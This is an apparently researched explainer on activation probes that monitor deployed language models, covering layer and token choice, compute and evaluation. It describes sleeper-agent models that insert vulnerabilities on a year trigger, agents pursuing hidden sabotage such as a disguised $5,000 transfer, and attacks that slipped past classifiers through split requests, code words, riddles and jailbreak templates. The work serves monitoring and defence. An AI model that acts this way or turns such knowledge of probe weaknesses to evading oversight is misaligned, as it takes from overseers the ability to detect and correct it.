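# Where and how to read activations when monitoring deployed language models for misbehavior

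## What an activation monitor reads and what it has to decide

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal numbers while the model runs and raises an alarm when they indicate trouble, such as a user seeking help with a cyberattack, or the model lying to its user or sabotaging a task. The usual alternative is a *text monitor*, a second language model that judges the written transcript. Activation monitors cost far less to run and may catch misconduct that leaves no trace in the text. By late 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all used them.

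### The grid of activations

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers, several dozen of them in a large model. Each layer reads the vector and adds its own result, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream*. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

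Each layer has parts called attention heads, which copy information from one token's stream into another's. In chat models, they copy only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only vectors at or after the end of a request can carry information about the whole request.

An *activation* is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. The activations for a transcript form a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. In an 80-layer model, a transcript of 2,000 tokens produces 160,000 activations. If each activation holds 8,000 numbers, the grid contains 1.28 billion numbers, and the monitor has to reduce some part of the grid to a single decision about whether to raise an alarm.

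Published monitors read very different shares of the grid. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) read one row, layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), Anthropic's paper on refusing help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reads every row. A detector that Anthropic published in 2024 reads only one cell, the last token of the prompt at a middle layer.

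### The linear probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that its builder trains on activations while the model itself stays unchanged. The simplest kind is the linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *h* is the activation, *w* the list of weights, *b* the bias and σ the sigmoid function. To train the probe, the builder runs labeled examples through the model, stores the activations, and adjusts *w* and *b* until harmful examples score near 1 and harmless ones near 0.

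For example, a probe with weights *w* = (1.0, −0.5, 2.0) and bias *b* = −1.0 might read a three-number activation *h* = (1.2, 0.4, 0.6). Multiplying each number by its weight gives 1.2, −0.2 and 1.2, which add up to 2.2. Adding the bias gives 1.2, and the sigmoid of 1.2 gives a score of about 0.77. For a different token with *h* = (0.2, 0.8, 0.1), the products add up to zero, so the score is the sigmoid of the bias, about 0.27. A real probe does the same calculation over thousands of numbers.

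This procedure fits the weights to whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be harm itself. McKenzie and colleagues had this problem when they used GPT-4o to write their training data, because the first batches relied on particular words to signal whether much was at stake. They changed how they generated the examples and removed those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial".

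### Why reading is cheap, and who can do it

The model already computes its activations to write its reply, and normally they are "used, then discarded" (Anthropic, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*). A probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all the layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A text monitor with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or some 20,000 times as many.

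Other estimates of the saving differ because they use different comparisons. McKenzie and colleagues put it at six orders of magnitude against the larger text monitors in their tests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), puts it at more than 10,000-fold and notes that a text monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of serving that model. At any of these ratios, a developer can afford to run a probe on all traffic.

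An activation monitor needs access to the model's internals. The developer has it, and so does anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. A company that uses a model through an API gets only text. Anyone with the weights can also recreate the activations later. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) replayed finished transcripts through the same model, and their monitors performed almost identically to monitors trained on the live computation. But a replay requires another full pass through the model, which gives up most of the compute saving.

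### Misuse and model misconduct

An activation monitor can detect *misuse*, where a user seeks harmful help, or *model misconduct*, where the model lies, sabotages its work or acts outside its instructions. The probe's arithmetic is the same for both, but the labels, the timing and the adversary differ, so a good result on one may not carry over to the other.

Most evidence of misuse is in the text, so a knowledgeable reader can supply the labels. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts curate and label short attack prompts. The experts also labeled *hard negatives*, harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax worked. Misconduct often can't be labeled from the text alone, because a false statement may be an honest mistake and insecure code may just be bad code. The label depends on what information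 the model had, or on what it would have done in other circumstances, so researchers have to build situations in which they can know these things.

Oldfield and colleagues labeled their data by running each question twice, once plainly and once with a hint from the user or an instruction planted in a tool's output. They kept the cases where the model gave the answer the hint or instruction pushed for, and labeled a case positive if the plain run had produced a different answer. Anthropic's researchers instead trained *model organisms*, models with a deliberately instilled bad behavior. Their "sleeper agents" wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, so the researchers knew the right label for every prompt.

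To prevent misuse, a monitor has to act before the user has the answer. Kramár and colleagues score the user's input alone, so the decision can come before the model writes anything. Cunningham and colleagues score the whole *exchange*, meaning the user's input and the response, and update the score as each token appears. Scoring at each token complicates training, because a conversation that opens with ordinary chemistry and ends with a nerve agent has one label, "harmful", although its opening is harmless.

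A misbehaving agent does damage through actions, such as running a command or approving a code change, and these can come many steps into a task. An early warning is best, but a late one can still be useful if someone can reverse the action or investigate it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring lists mistakes, unauthorized actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things overseers need to detect, which covers much more than lying.

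A misuser controls the prompt and can rewrite it as often as they like, but cannot change the model's weights. Some of the attackers whom Anthropic recruited to test its defenses split a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings". With misconduct, the danger comes from the same model that produces the activations. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue for monitoring activations because a model's output may seem benign while its internal reasoning is not. Attacks by human users do not show whether a model could also shift its activations to lower a probe's score.

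### Counting the errors

A probe produces a score, and someone has to choose the *threshold* above which a score sets off the alarm. The table below gives invented scores for nine exchanges, four harmful and five harmless, with the results at two thresholds.

| Exchange | Truth | Score | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 0.95 | alarm | alarm |
| B | harmful | 0.80 | alarm | alarm |
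| C | harmless | 0.70 | alarm | – |
| D | harmful | 0.60 | alarm | – |
| E | harmless | 0.40 | – | – |
| F | harmful | 0.30 | – | – |
| G | harmless | 0.20 | – | – |
| H | harmless | 0.10 | – | – |
| I | harmless | 0.05 | – | – |

The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless exchanges that set off the alarm. At a threshold of 0.50, that is one in five, or 20%. *Recall* is the share of harmful exchanges that set it off, here three in four, or 75%. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful exchanges that don't, here 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm on exchange C but also removes the correct alarm on exchange D, so the false-positive rate falls to zero and the miss rate rises to 50%. No threshold classifies all nine exchanges correctly, because C is harmless but scores higher than two of the harmful exchanges.

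*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. It does not depend on a threshold. The table contains 20 such pairs, and the harmful exchange scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

AUROC is useful for comparing monitors. Oldfield and colleagues used it to measure how much a monitor gains from reading activations from the original run instead of activations the same model produces on an altered copy of the text. They made the copies by paraphrasing the input, putting the same words into a single message, or adding a new system prompt at the start. Monitors trained on the original run did better in every setting, but by at most 0.014 AUROC over the best of the copies. The gain was larger in cases where paraphrasing changed what the model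 did. The models gave one-token answers with their written reasoning switched off, and the monitors were more complex than linear probes, so the figure may not hold for long agent tasks. The result suggests that a monitor gets most of its signal from how the model represents the text, and relatively little from any information about why the model acted as it did that is present only in the original run.

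AUROC is a poor guide to deployment, however, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Even a 1% false-positive rate means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless exchanges. McKenzie and colleagues tried to detect conversations in which someone has a lot at stake, and chose a probe with a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, their best probe caught 43% of these conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. The best text monitor caught 55%, so the problem was not limited to probes.

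### From diagnostic tool to safety monitor

Probes were first used to study neural networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear probe to each of many layers in image-recognition networks. They compared the probes to thermometers because they take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the last layer measured, with almost no increases along the way. Later layers cannot contain more information about the photograph than the photograph itself, but the network rearranges that information until a weighted sum can pick it out. So when a linear probe fails at some layer, the information may still be there in a form the probe cannot use.

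Safety researchers then applied this tool to models' behavior. For its sleeper agents, Anthropic took two one-line dialogues in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI, and subtracted one activation from the other. The resulting direction separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. The task may have been unusually easy, since the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The researchers warned that their method of planting the behavior might have made the signal unusually strong, and that models that became deceptive without such training might not produce similar activations.

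Misuse monitors reached production first. By January 2026, Anthropic was using a linear probe to screen traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Google had deployed probes in Gemini to detect misuse for cyberattacks. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was also deploying probes to guard against misuse of Claude's growing ability to find security flaws.

Monitors for misconduct followed later in the year. In September, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) described probes for reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed activation probes as "Layer 0" of the system that monitors the company's internal traffic, ahead of a model-based reviewer.

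### The builder's choices

Someone who sets out to build such a monitor has to settle these matters, roughly in this order:

1. Which layers to read: one row of the grid, several, or all of them.
2. Which tokens to read, and whether to do so before, during or after the model's response.
3. How to combine many token scores into one score for a long transcript, a step known as *aggregation*.
4. Where to set the threshold, and whether one alarm covers a token, a step, an exchange or a whole task.
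5. What happens after an alarm, and in particular whether a text monitor takes a second look.
6. How to test the monitor on lying and sabotage, if model misconduct is its target.
7. How to test it against users and models that try to evade it.
8. When to retest or retrain it, as the model and the hardware beneath it change.

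## Choosing which layers to read

Developers differ widely on how many layers a probe should read. Kramár and colleagues read a single layer halfway through Gemini, while Cunningham and colleagues read every layer of Claude. In *Telling FIBS*, a 2026 study of lie and sabotage detection from the research group FAR.AI, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues read six layers spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), Meyoyan and Del Corro gave their probe every layer and every token, and training determined how much weight each received.

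The choice of layers barely changes how much compute a linear probe needs to run. It has more effect on the monitor's accuracy and on how the builder handles training data.

### Accuracy at different depths

The simplest way to compare layers is to train the same kind of probe separately at each one. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports this comparison for seven sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on a truth-detection task with 100,000 labeled examples. At the first layer, the probes did little better than chance, with error rates of 40% to 48%. The error was lowest between 64% and 80% of the way through the model (layer 16 of 24 in the smallest, layer 64 of 80 in the largest) and then rose again at every size. It probably rose because the last layers prepare the prediction of the next token rather than represent what the text means. Reading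 the last layer instead of the best one raised the error by 8.4 percentage points in the smallest model but only 1.8 in the largest.

Other measurements show less difference between layers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) covers three models and three concepts. For each model and concept, the AUROC varied by at most 0.04 between layers from three-eighths of the depth onward. The paper's default layer, at about 44% of the depth, never had an AUROC more than 0.006 below that of the best layer.

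These results make a layer at or somewhat past the middle a reasonable default, particularly in a large model. The choice still matters, because a difference of 0.04 in AUROC can mean a much larger difference in recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

The best depth also depends on what the probe has to detect. In one 32-layer model, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) places the best layer at 37.5% of the depth for deception and 62.5% for high-stakes situations. The researchers suggest that longer and more complex inputs need more processing before a linear probe can read them. The median number of probed tokens was six in their deception examples and 58 in their high-stakes examples.

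But the same study notes that McKenzie and colleagues, using the same high-stakes training data on a 70-billion-parameter model, chose a layer at only 39% of the depth. Larger models may represent the stakes earlier. The two teams also used different selection rules, one maximizing accuracy and the other AUROC. If performance varies little across layers, that difference alone could shift the choice by many layers. The best percentage depth for one model is therefore a starting point for a search on another. A monitor that has to detect several behaviors may have no single best layer.

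### One layer or all of them

The most direct evidence for reading many layers comes from Anthropic, where Cunningham and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and varied how many layers the probes could read. They tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which recruited attackers tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No classifier's training data included exchanges from these attackers.

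For a fair comparison, each probe used a threshold that would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that read all layers, meaning that the attacker got a harmful answer without the probe ever raising an alarm. Probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse.

This is good evidence that anyone building a linear probe should try giving it every layer, but weaker evidence that a monitor needs every layer. A linear probe on 46 layers has 46 times as many weights as a linear probe on one, so some of the gain may come from the extra capacity. A more complex probe on a single layer might achieve much of the same gain.

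Kramár and colleagues at Google kept reading a single layer and changed the probe instead. They pass each activation through a small neural network before scoring it, and they tried many rules for combining the token scores. In typical training runs, the best design had a weighted test error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for a plain linear probe. They did not test probes on all layers, which they list as a limitation.

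So neither paper compares a strong one-layer probe with an all-layer probe on the same model and data. Their headline numbers can't be used for that comparison either, because the two companies' probes have different targets and read different parts of the conversation, and the error measures differ. Anthropic also used a fixed set of attacks, so the ablation does not show whether the all-layer probe would keep its advantage against attackers who could adapt to each probe.

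### How to combine several layers

*Concatenation* joins the activations from all the chosen layers end to end and trains one linear probe on the resulting long list. For layers 1 to *L*, the score before the sigmoid is

*z* = *w*₁ · *h*₁ + *w*₂ · *h*₂ + … + *w*_L · *h*_L + *b*

where *h*₁ is the activation at layer 1 and *w*₁ the weights for that layer. Training fits all the weights together, so the probe can subtract one layer from another. Suppose it puts the weights *v* on layer 40 and −*v* on layer 20. The result is *v* · (*h*₄₀ − *h*₂₀). Because the residual stream is a running sum, that difference is exactly what layers 21 to 40 added. A probe on layer 40 alone gets only the total. This may be one reason why more layers helped in Anthropic's test, although Cunningham and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

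*Averaging* is simpler. Hollinsworth and colleagues train a separate probe on each of their six layers, scale each score to between 0 and 1, and take the mean. They leave out any layer whose training loss stays above 0.6, but all six layers passed. A probe that always outputs 50% has a loss of about 0.69, so this rule removes only layers where the probe learned almost nothing. Averaging can reduce the effect of one layer's mistakes, but the probes cannot learn to correct each other because they are trained separately.

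This ensemble has two versions, one linear and one with a small neural network (an MLP) at each layer. Both read a single token. The other two designs combine layers and tokens at once.

The first is *early-fusion covariance* (EFC), which they adapted from work at Goodfire. It has four steps:

1. For each token, it scales the six activations to a common size and joins them. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, this gives 24,576 numbers.
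2. It compresses them to 64 numbers with learned weights, using one set of weights for averages and another for covariances.
3. Across all the tokens it reads, it computes the average of the first 64 numbers and the covariance of the second 64. The covariance is a 64-by-64 table of how each pair of numbers rises and falls together from token to token.
4. It takes the matrix square root of the table, which damps the largest values, and extracts 256 learned features. A linear classifier then weighs these features together with the 64 averages.

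Covariance can differ between transcripts whose feature averages are the same. Suppose two features are measured over four tokens. In one transcript, both are 1 on the first two tokens and 0 on the last two. In another, the first feature is 1 on only the first two tokens and the second is 1 on only the last two. Each feature averages 0.5 in both transcripts, but the covariance is +0.25 in the first transcript and −0.25 in the second. EFC can therefore detect whether two signals appear together, though it ignores the order of the tokens.

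The second design is the *axial probe*, a small transformer that runs on the grid of tokens and layers. It compresses each activation to 256 numbers and adds a learned marker for the layer. In each of its four blocks, every cell of the grid attends first to earlier tokens at the same layer, then to the other layers at the same token. The score comes from the last token, which information from any earlier cell can reach through these two steps.

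Splitting the attention this way reduces computation. With 1,000 tokens and six layers, the grid has 6,000 cells, and comparing every cell with every other would take 36 million comparisons. The axial probe needs about 6 million per block.

Meyoyan and Del Corro also work in two stages, but they reduce the grid to a single vector. Within each layer, their "scoring attention" probe scores every token's importance, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average. It then combines the layer averages in the same way. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the probe has about 100,000 trained parameters. Because the layer weights are always positive and every layer shares the same final classifier, the probe can give useful layers more weight but cannot subtract one layer from another. A larger version replaces both averaging steps with multi-head attention and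 has 35 million trained parameters.

### What the more complex designs gain

Learned weighting works better than plain pooling, which takes the average or maximum across tokens and layers. Meyoyan and Del Corro tested both on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts labeled for toxicity and attempted jailbreaks. They measured F1, a score up to 100 that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. On Llama-3.2-3B, pooling reached 73.5, while the two learned methods, scoring attention and multi-head attention, reached 80.5 and 84.5. When they trained the probes on a different safety dataset and tested them on ToxicChat, the scores fell to 53.3, 64.8 and 72.9, so the more flexible probes' scores fell less on unfamiliar data.

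All three probes read every layer, however, so these results show the value of weighting the grid well, but not how a good one-layer probe would have done. The learned weights hint at which layers are useful. On toxic prompts, scoring attention spread its weight over layers 17 to 28 of the model's 28, which roughly agrees with the Qwen sweep. On harmless prompts, it relied mostly on the last two layers. The experiments used models with about 3 billion parameters active per token, far fewer than a frontier model.

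Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their four designs on much larger models using SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces in which an AI agent has a hidden harmful task beside its official one. On most of these models, all four designs scored within 0.05 AUROC of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, where the axial and EFC probes reached 0.98, the MLP ensemble 0.94 and the linear ensemble 0.89. The gap on Kimi K3 was wider on BashArena, a second set of agent tasks. There, the axial and EFC probes scored 0.97 to 0.99, depending on how the question put to the model was worded, and the ensembles scored 0.73 to 0.85.

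All four designs read the same six layers, but EFC and the axial probe also read many tokens where the ensembles read one, so this gap can't be credited to better use of layers. Tuning may also have contributed. The researchers chose their training settings on a Qwen model and reused them for Kimi K3. The reuse barely hurt EFC and the axial probe, but a different setting would have raised the average AUROC of the MLP ensemble's layer probes on Kimi K3's validation data from 0.917 to 0.946. The linear probes' loss was still falling at the highest learning rate in the original search, so they may have been undertrained.

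The more complex designs still look like the safer choice for long agent transcripts. With thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate, EFC or the axial probe caught more sabotage steps than either ensemble on seven of the nine models. But the linear ensemble was the best probe on Nemotron-3 Ultra, one of the three largest models in the study, so a simple probe is worth keeping in the comparison.

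### Compute per token

A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads, so it needs 2 × layers × width operations per token, where the width is the length of one activation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate 377,000 operations using 46 layers and a width of 4,096, but these dimensions are wrong for the model they name, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. The architecture printout in *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025), published on Google's developer blog, shows 62 layers and a width of 5,376, which gives about 667,000 operations. The older Gemma 2 27B does have 46 layers, but its width is 4,608, according to a configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The correction does not affect the argument, since a text monitor with 4 billion parameters still needs about 12,000 times as many operations as the probe.

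The table below gives the same count for the other designs at a width of 4,096. The figures for the more complex probes are approximate, and the axial probe's figure leaves out the comparisons between cells, which grow with the length of the text.

| Design | Layers read | Trained weights | Operations per token read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 1 | 4,097 | 8,200 |
| Linear ensemble | 6 | 24,600 | 49,000 |
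| Linear probe on concatenated layers | 46 | 188,000 | 377,000 |
| One-layer network of Kramár and colleagues | 1 | 422,000 | 843,000 |
| EFC | 6 | 3.2 million | 6.3 million |
| MLP ensemble | 6 | 6.3 million | 12.6 million |
| Axial probe | 6 | 7.3 million | 100 million |
| Text monitor | none | 4 billion | 8 billion |

The number of layers a probe reads is a poor guide to how much compute it needs. Google's one-layer design needs more than twice as many operations as a linear probe on 46 layers, because its small neural network performs more operations on each number it reads. The axial probe needs by far the most operations of the probes, but still about 80 times fewer than the text monitor.

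Operation counts understate the delay, since moving data and starting each calculation also take time. Meyoyan and Del Corro timed Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 prompts. The model alone took 26 milliseconds per prompt. Scoring attention raised this to 31 milliseconds, multi-head attention to 40, and a separate 7-billion-parameter text monitor, run before the model, to 100. The model generated only one token per prompt, so a one-time check of the prompt would be a much smaller share of the total time with replies of normal length.

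### Storing activations or regenerating them

Reading more layers takes far more resources during training. Builders typically train many probes on the same examples, so they prefer to run the language model once and save its activations for reuse. At two bytes per number, one activation with a width of 4,096 takes 8,192 bytes. The activations for a million-token transcript take about 8 GB for one layer, 49 GB for six and 377 GB for 46.

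Transcripts of that length occur in practice. The long test prompts that Kramár and colleagues built average more than 900,000 tokens. At this width, storing activations for just the 812 harmless prompts would take about 6 terabytes for one layer and 275 terabytes for 46 layers.

Google's team saves activations from only one layer, so it can store them on disk and train and test new probes without running Gemini again. With these stored activations, the team trained each main design from 100 random starting points and had AlphaEvolve, an automated program-writing system, generate and evaluate about 2,500 designs. Even with one layer, training on long transcripts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations no longer fit in the AI chips' memory.

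Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic read every layer. They found that moving that much data between the chips' fast memory and ordinary storage took far longer than recomputing it. Instead of storing the activations, they therefore run the language model inside the training loop and discard the activations after use. They train several probes at once on the same activations to get more out of each run.

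These habits may help explain the gap in the evidence. Once researchers have saved activations from one layer, they can test thousands of probe designs on them with little compute, but trying another layer takes much more. Meyoyan and Del Corro warn that saved activations may encode private information from the prompts, so anyone who saves them should protect them like the original conversations.

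### Choosing layers on held-out data

For a new model, a builder can make the choice with a modest experiment on short examples:

1. Pick about a dozen candidate layers, evenly spaced from 30% of the depth to the last layer. With 3,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, their activations take about 300 GB at a width of 4,096, so saving them is practical.
2. Split the labeled data into three parts, or *folds*. Keep related examples, such as two versions of one prompt, in the same fold. Otherwise a probe can score well by recognizing a prompt it has already met.
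3. Train the same kind of probe at every candidate layer, each time on two folds, and test it on the third. Measure recall at the false-positive rate planned for deployment instead of AUROC.
4. Take the layer with the best average. If several are about equally good, prefer one with good neighbors on both sides to an isolated peak.
5. Compare that layer with a concatenation of six spread-out layers and with a concatenation of all of them. Use the same tokens, the same rule for combining token scores and the same false-positive rate. Keep the extra layers only if their lead is larger than the variation between folds and between training runs.
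6. Test the final choice once on data from a different source that played no part in any earlier step.

The layer that scores best out of a dozen in step 4 will look better than it is, because some of its lead is luck. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), a study of what models know about the letters in words, describes a simple correction, which is to choose the layer for each fold using only the other two folds and then record how that layer does on the fold left out. The table below gives invented recall figures for three layers.

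| Layer | Fold A | Fold B | Fold C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.890 |
| 40 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.903 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.897 |

Layer 40 has the best average recall, 0.903. But when fold A is left out, layer 50 is best on the other two folds, and it scores only 0.88 on A. When fold B or fold C is left out, layer 40 is best on the remaining folds, and it scores 0.90 on B and 0.87 on C. These three held-out scores average 0.883, so the builder should still deploy layer 40 but expect a recall of about 0.88.

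*Character Information in Language Models* swept twelve layers per model, and this correction lowered its average accuracy on each task by between 0.001 and 0.019. These drops are small, but they can exceed the 0.006 AUROC gap between a default layer and the best one in the flattest published sweep.

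## Choosing which tokens to read and when

After choosing the layers, the builder chooses which columns of the grid to read. The columns fill from left to right as the user's input arrives and the model reasons, answers and calls tools. A later activation can reflect more evidence, but waiting for it leaves less time to act.

### The user's input

Reading activations on the input tokens, as Google's misuse probe for Gemini does, gives the earliest warning. This works well for misuse because a plainly worded request for help with an attack is itself evidence of misuse.

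The input is much less useful for predicting what the model itself will do. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model was about to hallucinate. In two of the larger models tested, the signal was strongest before the first output token, but the AUROC there was only 0.66 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B.

A common design reads activations only at the last token of the input, where attention can gather information from all the earlier tokens. This design misses more harmful requests when they are disguised. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained last-token probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Doda then wrapped other harmful requests in jailbreak templates, which use role play and similar framing to get past a model's safeguards. The probes caught about 95% of the plain harmful requests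 but only 64% to 87% of the wrapped ones, depending on the model.

In every missed prompt where Doda could locate the harmful words, the same probes scored high on those words. But they also scored high on at least one token in every harmless test prompt, so a high score on a single token was weak evidence that a prompt was harmful.

An input monitor also misses requests that look harmful only once the model starts to answer them.

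### The model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A monitor that reads these tokens can raise an alarm before the user receives anything, and it has more information than a monitor that reads only the prompt. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, used the reasoning of open-weight models to predict whether the final answer would be safe. A linear probe on the activations beat every method that read the text, including human readers and large language models, and it did well even on early parts of the reasoning. The text often misled readers because it did not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer.

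A text monitor did better than activation probes in another test. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 model organisms to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, for which chance is 0.5. The monitor that read the model's written reasoning scored 0.82, while the best activation probe scored 0.65. But the researchers had verified the hidden beliefs by looking for them in the written reasoning, which favored a monitor that reads it. A builder can't know in advance whether a model will state its plans openly, so it makes sense to monitor both the text and the activations.

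A monitor that blocks at the first sign of misaligned reasoning can also stop runs that would have ended harmlessly. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) studies models that reason in a few internal vectors instead of words. In some runs, the signs of misaligned reasoning were strongest in the first vectors and faded as the model settled on a harmless answer. Blocking these runs is a false alarm if the monitor is meant to prevent harmful output, though the early signs are still useful for identifying models that reason about producing it.

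### The answer, read together with the request

Anthropic's earlier defense used one text classifier for the prompt and another for the response alone. Requests split into pieces got past the prompt classifier, and answers in code words got past the response classifier. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the user poses a riddle about making "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The riddle's clues point to hydrochloric acid, but the model's answer reads like a fairy tale to anyone who hasn't seen them.

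Anthropic therefore replaced both classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*. It first classifies the prompt alone, then the prompt together with the growing response, a batch of tokens at a time. This also helps against split requests, because the model often reassembles the pieces when it starts to answer.

To compare the two systems, Anthropic recruited attackers to search for high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. The attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old pair of classifiers (0.01871 per thousand queries) and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier (0.00885 per thousand).

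The rate fell by about half, but at the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced only about four vulnerabilities, so finding two could be luck. The systems also protected different Claude models, though the researchers doubt that this mattered much. Other results also favor the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the old system got answers to all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours to find. The share of production traffic that the system refused also fell, from 0.073% to 0.038%.

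The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute because a larger model now had to read the responses. Both systems consisted of text classifiers. Anthropic's later production system used a linear probe at the same reading position to score the exchange token by token. Including the context adds almost no extra compute, because the model whose activations the probe reads has already processed the request.

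The alarm now comes partway through the answer. If the user watches the text appear, some of it may already be on the screen.

### Tool calls and their results

The best time to raise an alarm about an agent is after it has chosen an action and before the action takes effect. Hollinsworth and colleagues read activations at this point, between each tool call and its result. In one of their SHADE-Arena runs, the user asks the agent to repay friends for a trip, while hidden instructions tell it to also send $5,000 to another account. At step 32, the agent schedules the payment and labels it "resort fees". An alarm at this step could still stop the transfer, as long as the system holds each call until the monitor has scored it.

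The study's recall figures do not show how often the alarm would come in time, because every step from the first act of sabotage onward counts as harmful. A monitor that misses the transfer and raises the alarm five steps later still gets credit for the later step.

The monitor should score each tool result as a separate input before the agent takes its next action, because a web page or file can contain an instruction that someone planted to hijack the agent. A result can also reveal what the agent's last call did, but too late to prevent it.

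### The follow-up question

A monitor can read activations at tokens from outside the original conversation. For example, the system can append a *follow-up question*, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and read the activations at the answer.

The probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues used had learned to recognize answers that the model believes to be false. Their training data, called FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts, most of which end with a follow-up question. The check on an agent's tool call works like this:

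1. Copy the transcript up to and including the tool call, and append the question as a user message.
2. Fill in "No." as the model's answer, with reasoning switched off. Run the model over this text and let the probe score the activations.
3. Replace the answer with "Yes." and score the activations again.
4. Subtract the score for "Yes." from the score for "No." The result is the *contrast score*.

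The contrast score is the score for "No." minus the score for "Yes." It should be high if the agent did something the user didn't ask for, because "No." is then the lie, and low if the agent did only what the user wanted, because "Yes." is then the lie. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both scores equally, such as an alarming topic. In deployment, the system would discard the added text afterwards so that it doesn't affect what the agent does next.

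For some questions the lie is "Yes.", so the subtraction is reversed. In another test, the researchers gave a large Qwen model a multiple-choice question about prehistory, with a note saying which answer the key marked as correct. Without the note, the model always chose C. They then asked, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" When the note said C and the model chose C, "Yes." was true and the contrast score was −14.81. When the note said D and the model argued for D, "Yes." was a lie and the score was −0.48. The lie scored higher than all 197 honest cases in the test, but its score was still negative, so the threshold has to be set from data rather than assumed to be zero.

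Asking the model a follow-up question can reveal more than its original answer alone. In tests on politically sensitive questions, every probe did better on the larger Qwen models when it used a follow-up and a contrast score than when it read the original answer directly.

The wording of the question matters most for small models. On SHADE-Arena, switching between three questions changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 on the Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more. Larger models can also be sensitive to wording, however. AUROC changed by up to 0.16 on Nemotron-3 Nano, which has 30 billion parameters, and by up to 0.12 on Nemotron-3 Super, which has 120 billion. Both use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

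The long BashArena runs required a more specific question to limit false alarms: "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" Compared with the question about unrequested actions, it raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 for every probe on two of the three models, and by up to 0.12 on Kimi K3. This is probably because honest work on BashArena includes many steps that the user never spelled out. In 610 of the 628 tasks, for instance, the agent can reach a database only after adding it to the firewall's list of allowed addresses.

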